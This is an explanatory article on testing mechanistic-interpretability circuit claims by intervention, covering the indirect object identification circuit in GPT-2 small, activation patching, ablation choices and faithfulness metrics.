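# Testing a Neural Network Circuit by Intervention

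## What a circuit claim says and how an intervention tests it

A neural network circuit is a part of a trained network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name or continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's outputs by the calculations inside it. Circuits are appealing because even a small language model contains millions of learned numbers, and a researcher could ignore most of them when explaining one behaviour.

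Experiments can show that a claim of this kind is false. If the named components produce the behaviour, it should survive when they run alone and fail when they are removed. Giving them values from a different input should shift the output in a direction the researcher can predict. These experiments are interventions. An intervention sets an internal activation (a value the network computes between input and output) to a chosen value during a forward pass (a single run of the network) and lets everything downstream recompute.

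### The network as a graph

The computation in a typical language model forms a directed graph without loops, in which each node is a step and each edge carries a step's result to a later step that uses it as input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this computation graph as a causal graph. This is reasonable because the network computes each node only from its incoming edges. Unlike researchers in medicine or economics, who have to infer which variables affect which, a researcher studying a neural network has the complete wiring, can set any node to any value, and can rerun the identical case as often as needed. But the researcher doesn't know in advance which nodes matter for a given behaviour.

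Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the dominant architecture for language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. In each layer, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) read this vector and add to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while the MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities.

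An attention head computes a query vector for the position it writes to, and a key and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and a key determines how much weight, or attention, the head gives to that key's position. The head then sums the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and writes it into the residual stream. An earlier component can therefore affect the head through the query or the keys, which determine where it attends, and through the values, which determine what it carries over.

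Because components only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, with the normalisation steps left out, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLP layers up to layer ℓ. A component late in the network thus has a direct connection from every component in the layers before it, and not just from the layer underneath. The edges add up quickly. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that has only 12 layers of 12 heads each.

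How finely to cut the network is the researcher's choice. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several options: whole heads and MLP layers, separate nodes for queries, keys and values, individual neurons, or a separate node for each token position. A circuit claim makes sense only relative to such a choice. Given a graph, the circuit is the subgraph that supposedly carries out the behaviour, and the complement is everything in the graph that is not in the circuit. To run the circuit alone, researchers let its own edges carry their ordinary values and intervene on the complement. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, each node v receives as its input

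Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ], over all edges e from an earlier node u to v

Here i_e is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for an edge in the complement. z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on a corrupted prompt, a matched prompt that lacks the information needed for the behaviour. The formula gives the ordinary run if every edge is in the circuit, and the run on the corrupted prompt if none is.

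### Why watching activations cannot settle the matter

An easier way to study a network is to record its activations and look for patterns in them. Between 2017 and 2019 many researchers did this with probing classifiers, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a larger model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Mueller and colleagues note that probing studies often did not verify their claims causally.

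Suppose that a head copies the name "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position, but no later component, including the final matrix, is affected by what it wrote. A probe would recover "Mary" from that position every time, and the head's attention pattern would look convincing, with a heavy weight on the right word. Yet deleting the head would not change the output. Further recording would not reveal that the copy is unused, because used and unused copies can look the same in the recordings.

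Changing the activation tells the two apart. Let m be some score of the output on input x, and let z be the activation in question. The effect of the intervention is

m(x) − m(x | do(z = z′))

that is, the score in the ordinary run minus the score when the experimenter forces z to take the value z′. The "do" comes from the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, and it marks a value that someone imposed, as opposed to one that someone merely observed. The prompt stays fixed and so does every learned parameter, so any difference in the score must come from z. In the made-up case the difference is zero.

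A single number of this kind supports only a limited conclusion. A large effect means the output depends on z for this input and this replacement value, but a poorly chosen replacement can disturb the network in ways that have little to do with the behaviour. A small effect is also ambiguous, because another component may compensate for the change.

### From image features to the indirect object

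Present circuit tests build on two lines of work from 2020. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues described image-recognition networks as features (directions in activation space with a recognisable meaning) connected by learned weights to form circuits. Jesse Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They compared prompts such as "The nurse said that" with versions that replaced the profession with "man", and used interventions to score the causal importance of individual neurons and attention heads.

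Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, brought the two together. Their circuit consists of model components, a coarser unit than Olah's features, and they found and tested it mainly by intervention. Its subject is indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small receives a sentence such as

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice. A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, striking out any that occur twice, and giving the one that is left.

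Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. The mean over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so on a prompt at the mean, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". But the right name gets an average probability of only 49%, and most of the remainder goes to continuations that are neither name.

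To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the logits. For each head in turn, they replaced what it sends directly to the logits with what it would send on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured the change in logit difference. The logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero) and rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10. They then looked for heads that affect the queries of the first three, then for heads that affect the values of those newly found heads, and so on towards the input. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

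| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
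| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies by head |

In the example sentence, the Previous Token Heads write information at "went" about the token before it, "John". At the second "John", the Induction Heads match the name to this information and attend to "went", while the Duplicate Token Heads match it directly to the first "John". Both classes write a signal indicating that the name is repeated and where it appeared before. The S-Inhibition Heads move this signal to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" (with an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object) and copy that name to the output.

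The Negative Name Mover Heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging helps the model avoid a heavy penalty when its answer is wrong. The Backup Name Mover Heads normally do little, but take over the copying when someone disables the Name Mover Heads. They are a real counterpart to the made-up head above. Four of the eight have attention patterns much like those of the Name Mover Heads, so someone who only observed them would have given both groups the same role.

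Wang and colleagues never intervened on the MLP layers when testing the circuit, so the complement consists only of attention heads, and "running the circuit alone" means running it with every MLP layer still active. Those layers strongly affect the output. In a side experiment, disabling all of them except the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, which means that the model preferred the wrong name. The often-quoted figure that the circuit takes up 1.1% of the network counts pairs of a head and a token position and excludes the MLP layers.

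The search took a lot of manual work, and later researchers automated it. ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, goes through the graph from output to input, replaces each edge's value with a corrupted one, and drops the edge if the output distribution changes by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting every edge from only two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, so that an edge does not score zero just because the gradient is zero at the clean input. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges can be removed from the network.

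### Where the behaviour sits and what the parts compute

The account of the IOI circuit contains two claims. The location claim is that 26 specific heads, and the connections between them, produce the behaviour. The computation claim is that these heads detect a repeated name, suppress it and copy the name that remains. A sceptic could accept the first claim and reject the second, because much of the evidence for the location has no bearing on the computation.

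For example, disabling the four S-Inhibition Heads cuts the logit difference, which is evidence that they matter, but it doesn't show what they send to the Name Mover Heads. They could send the identity of the repeated name, so that attention avoids "John" wherever it appears. Or they could send the position of the first "John", so that attention avoids that position whatever word is there. Disabling the heads destroys the signal and lowers the logit difference in either case.

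To separate the two accounts, an experimenter needs an intervention for which they predict different results. One is to take the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from a run on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and put them into the run on the original sentence. Both sentences repeat "John", but the first "John" and "Mary" have swapped places. If the heads send the identity of the repeated name, the model should still answer "Mary". If they send the place of its first occurrence, the Name Mover Heads should now avoid the place where "Mary" appears, and the model should answer "John". Wang and colleagues ran experiments of this design and found that the heads send both signals, with place the stronger of the two.

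The automated methods only locate the circuit. Conmy and colleagues treat isolating the subgraph as a step before forming and testing hypotheses about what each node does. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the same task in a model with a different architecture, says the major drawback of these methods is that they do not yet interpret the nodes they return, beyond tying them to particular tokens. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* warns that even a circuit that reproduces the full model's outputs exactly may misrepresent how the model arrives at them.

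Even in the IOI circuit, where the researchers studied each class of head by hand, the evidence for what each class computes is uneven. It is strongest for the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues used the learned matrices to calculate what each of these heads would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token Heads, they checked attention on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 behaved as expected of Duplicate Token Heads, but head 0.10 did not stand out. They say they had no time to test whether the query and key matrices of these heads detect a match between two tokens.

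Earlier research named the Induction Heads for continuing repeated patterns. After "A B … A", this type of head raises the score of "B". On the example sentence, that would favour "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help with the task. In the IOI circuit, the later heads instead use the Induction Heads' output as a pointer to where "John" appeared before, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how that happens. A head's label may therefore describe what it does on other text, and finding out what it computes on this text requires a separate test.

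## Writing down the prediction and choosing the score

The claim that 26 heads in GPT-2 small carry out indirect object identification is too loose for an experiment to contradict. Suppose a researcher ablates all the other heads by replacing their outputs to remove the information they carry, and the logit difference drops by a third. A supporter of the circuit could point to the two thirds that remain, and a critic to the third that is gone. To avoid this, she should decide before the run which prompts to use, what to intervene on, which output to measure, how far and in which direction it should move, and what should stay unchanged.

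For the IOI circuit, a researcher could take new sentences from the same 15 templates and replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. She might predict that the mean logit difference will stay above 2.85, which is 80% of the full model's 3.56, and that replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads instead will bring it below 0.71, or 20%. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they make it possible for the results to contradict her prediction.

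Patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, so the choice of prompts determines what the prediction is about. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt picks out those that deal with the language. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, patching it has no effect, however much the model relies on it.

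The percentage of performance a circuit recovers also means little without the circuit's size, since the whole network always reaches 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

Researchers often leave out the last item, what should stay unchanged. Removing a set of heads can destroy a behaviour simply because the network needs those heads for almost everything. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure this by removing the same circuit while the model works on other tasks:

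net = min(1, loss on the target task) − average of max(0, loss on each other task)

Each loss is a fraction of what the model loses on that task when the researchers patch every candidate component. It is limited to between 0 and 1, so excess damage to the target task doesn't raise the score and an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods at destroying the target behaviour on four of five tasks. But its net score was negative on three, so removing the circuits it found hurt the other tasks more than the target. Many of its top-ranked heads were the same from task to task.

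The IOI circuit includes Induction Heads, which also continue repeated patterns, so we shouldn't expect that ability to survive removing the circuit. Subject-verb agreement would be a fairer control task than continuing repeated patterns.

### The four runs

An experimenter can start from a clean prompt, which calls for the behaviour, or a corrupted one, and can intervene on the circuit or its complement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the four resulting runs and the outcome a good circuit should produce in each.

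A made-up network with three components shows how they work. Its logit difference is

3a + b + 0.5c

where a, b and c are each 1 when the component has its clean value and 0 when it has its corrupted value. The claimed circuit is {a, b}, so the complement is {c}. The full model scores 4.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Prompt | Intervention | Prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
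| Clean | Ablate the complement | Behaviour stays | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.0 |
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Behaviour disappears | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean values | Behaviour returns | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.0 |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement's clean values | Behaviour stays absent | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

With thresholds at 80% and 20% of 4.5 (3.6 and 0.9), the circuit passes every test. A wrong claim such as {b, c} would fail, because the four runs would give 1.5, 3.0, 1.5 and 3.0.

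The runs agree in pairs because this network is additive. Each component adds its own term and none feeds into another, so ablating c on the clean prompt leaves the network in the same state as restoring a and b on the corrupted one. Removing the circuit also lowers the score by 4.0, the same amount that restoring it raises it.

Components in a transformer do feed into one another. Miller and colleagues point out that when an experimenter restores a circuit in a corrupted run, the clean signal can also travel through edges outside the circuit. Suppose c copied its value from a. Restoring a and b would then switch c on too and give 4.5, while ablating the complement on the clean prompt would hold c at 0 and still give 4.0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising (putting corrupted values into a clean run) and denoising (putting clean values into a corrupted run) are not symmetric. The gap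 between their results can be much wider where one component takes over from another.

### What each score misses

The logit difference is only one way to score these runs. Another is the probability of the right answer, which depends on the logits of all tokens t:

P(right) = exp(logit of right answer) / Σ exp(logit of t)

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer comes out on top. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the full model:

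KL = Σ P_full(t) · log( P_full(t) / P_circuit(t) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the made-up network can answer with only one of two names, its logit differences convert to the other scores as follows.

| Components with clean values | Logit difference | Probability of right name | Top answer | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c (full model) | 4.5 | 98.9% | right | 0 |
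| a and b (circuit) | 4.0 | 98.2% | right | 0.002 |
| c (complement) | 0.5 | 62.2% | right | 0.42 |
| none | 0 | 50% | tie | 0.63 |

Accuracy is the most misleading score here. The complement alone still picks the right name, so a researcher who scored only accuracy would conclude that removing the circuit does no harm. A researcher could also credit the whole result to one small contribution that happens to push the model past the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda still think accuracy can suit a final check on a finished circuit, since whether the model answers correctly is in a sense what people care about. That is reasonable for a circuit run alone, but the removal run above shows that a correct answer can hide a large effect.

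Probability is continuous, but it hardly changes near 0% and 100%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that a token's logit must rise by 9.22 to take its probability from 99% to 99.9999%, an increase of less than one percentage point. Log-probability has the same problem near 100%, rising by only 0.01 in this example. In the middle of the scale, probability is much more sensitive to changes in the logit. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

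Probability also can't fall below zero, whereas a logit difference has no lower limit. If corruption has already cut the probability of the right answer to 3%, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 points, which may be too little to notice. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda (2023) advise against using probability as a score in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They missed one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads when they used it.

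The logit difference also suits the residual stream because, apart from the effect of the final normalisation, a component's addition to the stream shifts the logit difference by the same amount whatever its starting value. But the logit difference doesn't detect changes that affect both names' logits equally. Zhang and Nanda consider this a strength because a head that raises the logits of all names helps the model produce a name but not choose between "Mary" and "John", so it shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit.

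The logit difference can also make a circuit look better than it is, because it ignores all other tokens. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2% and all other tokens 48%, while the circuit gives "Mary" 5%, "John" 0.2% and the others 94.8%. The logit difference is 3.2 in both cases, because "Mary" is 25 times as likely as "John" in both. But the two names together get 52% of the probability in the full model and only 5.2% in the circuit. The KL divergence does reflect this drop, and is 0.87 if the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

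A logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. When the corrupted prompt calls for the wrong answer, the model starts out strongly favouring it, so any patch that damages the network and flattens its output will look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

KL divergence measures changes anywhere in the output, including many unrelated to the task. A circuit that chooses perfectly between the two names still scores worse if it slightly changes the odds of "the" and "a". The logit difference is therefore the better score for a claim about the choice between the two names, while KL divergence is better for a claim about the model's next-token prediction as a whole.

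Computing several scores takes little extra work once the run is done. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, reports KL divergence and the accuracy of both the circuit and its complement. When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

### Normalised faithfulness

A logit difference of 4.0 is hard to judge without knowing that the full model reaches 4.5. Faithfulness, the closeness of the circuit's output to the full model's, therefore usually appears in a normalised form:

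faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the network with every component ablated. For the made-up network, the score is (4.0 − 0) / (4.5 − 0) = 0.89.

Researchers apply the same scale to the run that removes the circuit, but they report the result differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the fraction that remains and calls it completeness, with 0 as the ideal. The made-up circuit would get 0.5 / 4.5 = 0.11. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the fraction lost, with 1 as the ideal, which gives 0.89 for the same run.

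Some percentages leave out the empty circuit and divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, as Miller and colleagues do for the IOI circuit. This gives the same result as the normalised formula if the empty circuit scores zero. But suppose the corrupted prompt calls for the other name, so that the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit −4. A circuit that scores 0 does no better than chance at choosing between the names, yet its faithfulness is 0.5 by the normalised formula and 0 by simple division.

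Faithfulness can fall below 0 or exceed 1, even though it is normalised. If c counted against the right answer, with a weight of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the full model would score 3.5 and the circuit {a, b} would still score 4.0, for a faithfulness of 1.14. It exceeds 1 because the circuit leaves out a component that lowers the model's score, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small. A circuit containing only c would have a faithfulness of −0.5 / 3.5 = −0.14, since it scores lower than no circuit at all.

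Other extreme scores come from the denominator. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits behind a model's answers to individual multiple-choice questions. They scored each run by the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the incorrect ones.

| Question | Full model, clean prompt | Full model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
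| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 1 the corruption barely changed the model's score, so the formula divides by about 0.12 and inflates a modest gap. On question 2 the model did better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one. The circuit did worse than both, but because the numerator and denominator are both negative, the result looks like an overshoot.

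Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative:

1 − min( |full model − circuit| / |full model − empty circuit|, 1 )

The bounded version penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and gives the three circuits 0, 0.68 and 0. It is easier to average and compare, but it can make a bad test look sound. On question 2 the corruption had helped the model, so it is unclear what recovering the clean score would prove. The score of 0.68 does not show this problem, but reporting the three raw values next to the ratio would.

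### The order of averaging

A test normally covers many prompts, and researchers can average before or after they divide. Suppose there are two prompts and the empty circuit scores 0 on both.

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the means is 2 / 2.25, or 89%, and the mean of the ratios is 137.5%. The same circuit appears to fall slightly short by the first measure and greatly overshoot by the second. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides the means, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) averages the ratios.

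Dividing the means weights each prompt's ratio by the full model's score on it, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. Averaging the ratios weights all prompts equally, so prompts on which the model has almost no preference can dominate the result. If the full model had scored 0.05 on prompt 2, the mean of the ratios would be 1,037.5%, and Miller and colleagues found individual IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of the means is steadier, but it lets errors cancel. Here it is 89%, even though the circuit's score is 25% below the full model's on prompt 1 and twice the full model's on prompt 2.

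Conmy and colleagues note that the change in logit difference from model to circuit can be positive or negative, whereas KL divergence is never negative. Errors on different prompts therefore can't cancel when KL divergence is averaged. Researchers who prefer the logit difference can also prevent cancellation by averaging the absolute value of the change on each prompt, which gives 0.75 in this example.

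### Matching the model and getting the answer right

A circuit claim is about how the model works, including when it makes mistakes. Suppose GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "John" on some prompt, with a logit difference of −1, while the circuit correctly prefers "Mary", with +2. The circuit misrepresents the model here, yet it scores better than the model on accuracy, and also on average logit difference if the researcher treats higher as better. KL divergence penalizes the mismatch because it compares the circuit's output only with the full model's.

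With a small change, accuracy can also measure agreement with the full model, by counting how often the circuit picks the same answer as the model, right or wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* and find that many circuits that match the model's correct answers fail to reproduce most of its errors.

The distinction also affects how researchers compare methods for finding circuits. These methods typically produce circuits of increasing size, which give a curve of faithfulness against size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for these methods, summarises the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so a circuit that outperforms the full model raises it. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full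 model counts against the circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour.

CPR and CMD can rank the same circuits in opposite orders. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method with Matryoshka Attribution on twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. But its total for 1 − CMD across the twelve combinations was only 1.0, compared with 9.1 for their method. A perfect match on all twelve would total 12.

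## Choosing what to replace and what to put in its place

To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to overwrite the rest of the network. She has to choose how finely to divide the network, which token positions to overwrite, which values to put in, and whether to overwrite nodes, edges or paths. These choices determine what information still reaches the output, so the same circuit can get very different scores.

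### How finely to divide the network

The unit can be larger than a head, such as a whole layer, or smaller, such as a single neuron or a sparse feature that a separately trained model extracts from the activations. A larger unit is easier to test but carries more unrelated information. If one head handles both repeated names and punctuation, ablating it removes both.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) illustrates how much unneeded material a coarse unit can contain. The study uses flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 64 cell types and 604 connections between types, wired according to a map of real fly brains. Dhawan searched for sets of cell types that preserve the direction preferences of the model's motion-detecting cells. In six of ten models, the search succeeded after adding 4 to 9 types to a fixed core. These types brought 71 to 164 connections with them, but Dhawan could remove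 74–91% of those and still meet the criterion. The criterion was lenient, however. Only two of the six sets still passed when Dhawan also required response strengths close to the full model's.

At the other extreme, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use single neurons and single channels of the attention heads and residual stream as nodes, and individual nonzero weights as edges. Their circuit for closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It is this small partly because they trained the network with most of its weights fixed at zero. Circuits pruned in the same way from an ordinary network with a similar training loss were roughly 16 times larger. Fine units are therefore most practical when the network is sparse, but Gao and colleagues say such networks are very inefficient to train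 and run.

For an ordinary network, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to smaller components, and only then testing the connections between them. Patching several layers together can help when single layers have little effect, but the result then applies to the group as a whole and doesn't show that any particular layer in it matters. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may work together, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from passing through the window.

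### Nodes, edges and paths

Ablating a node replaces its output for every later component that reads it. Ablating an edge replaces that output for only one of those components. Ablating a path changes the signal along one chain of components and leaves it intact on every other route, even routes that share an edge with that chain.

Suppose that component b adds the outputs of a and d, that c copies b, and that the logit difference is

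2a + b + 0.5c

On the clean prompt, a and d are both 1, so b and c are both 2 and the full model scores 5. The corrupted value of a is 0.

| Ablated | What the change reaches | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.0 |
| Node a | The output, b and c | 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Edge from a to b | b and c | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Path from a through b to the output | Only what b sends directly to the output | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.0 |

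Node ablation is the simplest method and suits a claim that certain components matter. Edge ablation suits a claim about which components communicate, and path ablation suits a claim about a particular route. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical when an experimenter patches whole nodes. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes the two, because it has an effect only in the second arrangement.

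Testing every path is rarely possible. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths over 12 layers, or about 95 quadrillion, compared with 32,491 edges. The name "path patching" can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues used it for the method with which they found the IOI circuit, but Miller and colleagues point out that this method amounts to replacing one edge at a time, with the MLP layers counted as part of the connection between two heads.

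A circuit with the wrong edges can pass a test that replaces only whole components. Wang and colleagues specified the edges of the IOI circuit but tested it by overwriting whole heads, which leaves all connections among the circuit's 26 heads in place, including those the circuit doesn't contain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the size of this effect on a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". One test kept only the edges the search selected, while a looser one kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the looser test. A circuit that passes only the looser test may include the right components, but its listed edges aren't enough to produce the behaviour.

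### Zeros and noise

Suppose a head writes a single number into the residual stream, 6 when the right answer is the first name in the sentence and 4 when it is the second. The constant part, about 5, might indicate to later components that the answer is a name. The 1 added to or subtracted from it shows which name.

Zero ablation replaces the number with 0. This removes both kinds of information, but it also gives later components a value they have never received. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Some of the damage may therefore come from the strange value rather than the missing information. Zero ablation is appropriate when the claim covers everything a component contributes, including what it contributes on every prompt.

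Zeroing everything outside a circuit can also make the circuit look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit for adapting language models to new languages with a control set of heads labelled "Near-zero". In Llama-3B, keeping only the control heads and zeroing the others preserved the most accuracy on several languages, but removing the control heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper attributes this to redundant heads in the network, or to zeroing the other heads having removed interference.

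Gaussian noise is another option that doesn't require a second prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the words that name the subject, ran the model on this damaged input, and restored clean activations one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer without any restoration.

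Zhang and Nanda compared two changes to the second "John" in IOI prompts. They either added noise to it or replaced it with a similar word, "Mary", which leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite answer. In clean runs, the Name Mover Heads' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. After the word replacement, the heads behaved the same way, with the roles of the two names reversed. With noise, they split their attention between the original indirect object (0.26) and the subject (0.21). When Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-Inhibition Heads, the logit difference recovered to 1.04 after the word replacement but only to 0.49 after the noise, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

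So the noise seems to disrupt how the Name Mover Heads work, as well as removing the information about the name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. But choosing between noise and word replacement can change where in the network a behaviour appears to be located. In the factual recall experiment, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement whenever possible, and noise when no analogous word exists or when the replacement would have a different number of tokens.

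### Means and values from other prompts

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. The head above would write 5 every time, which preserves the signal to expect a name but removes the information about which one. Mean ablation removes what varies across the chosen prompts and keeps what they have in common. The average can still be an unusual value; for example, this head never writes 5 on a real prompt.

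The choice of prompts matters as much as the averaging. Gao and colleagues average over all the text they trained the model on, so the mean keeps little that is specific to their task. Wang and colleagues average over IOI sentences with three different names, separately for each template and token position, so the mean preserves the sentence structure but removes the repeated name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averages over 96 IOI prompts and pools all token positions, so the mean also removes information that depends on position.

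Resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt. The head then writes 4 or 6, values that later components normally receive. But if the correct answer to the other prompt is the other name, the replacement removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one.

Miller and colleagues found a clear example in Pythia-2.8B, a language model that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they replaced every activation with its mean, accuracy fell to roughly a third, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%. It also fell to 0% when they tested the circuit for this task by resampling everything outside it. This score doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls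 the sport, not to isolate everything it needs. But 0% doesn't mean only that information was missing, since that would leave accuracy near a third.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence when resampling from a matched prompt. They work as follows on "Mary and John … John", where the answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted names | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
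| John and Mary … Mary | The right name, but not its position | The name itself |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name and its position | The name or its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All names, and none occurs twice | All of the above |

They recommend small changes for exploring what a component tracks. For confirming a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly processes.

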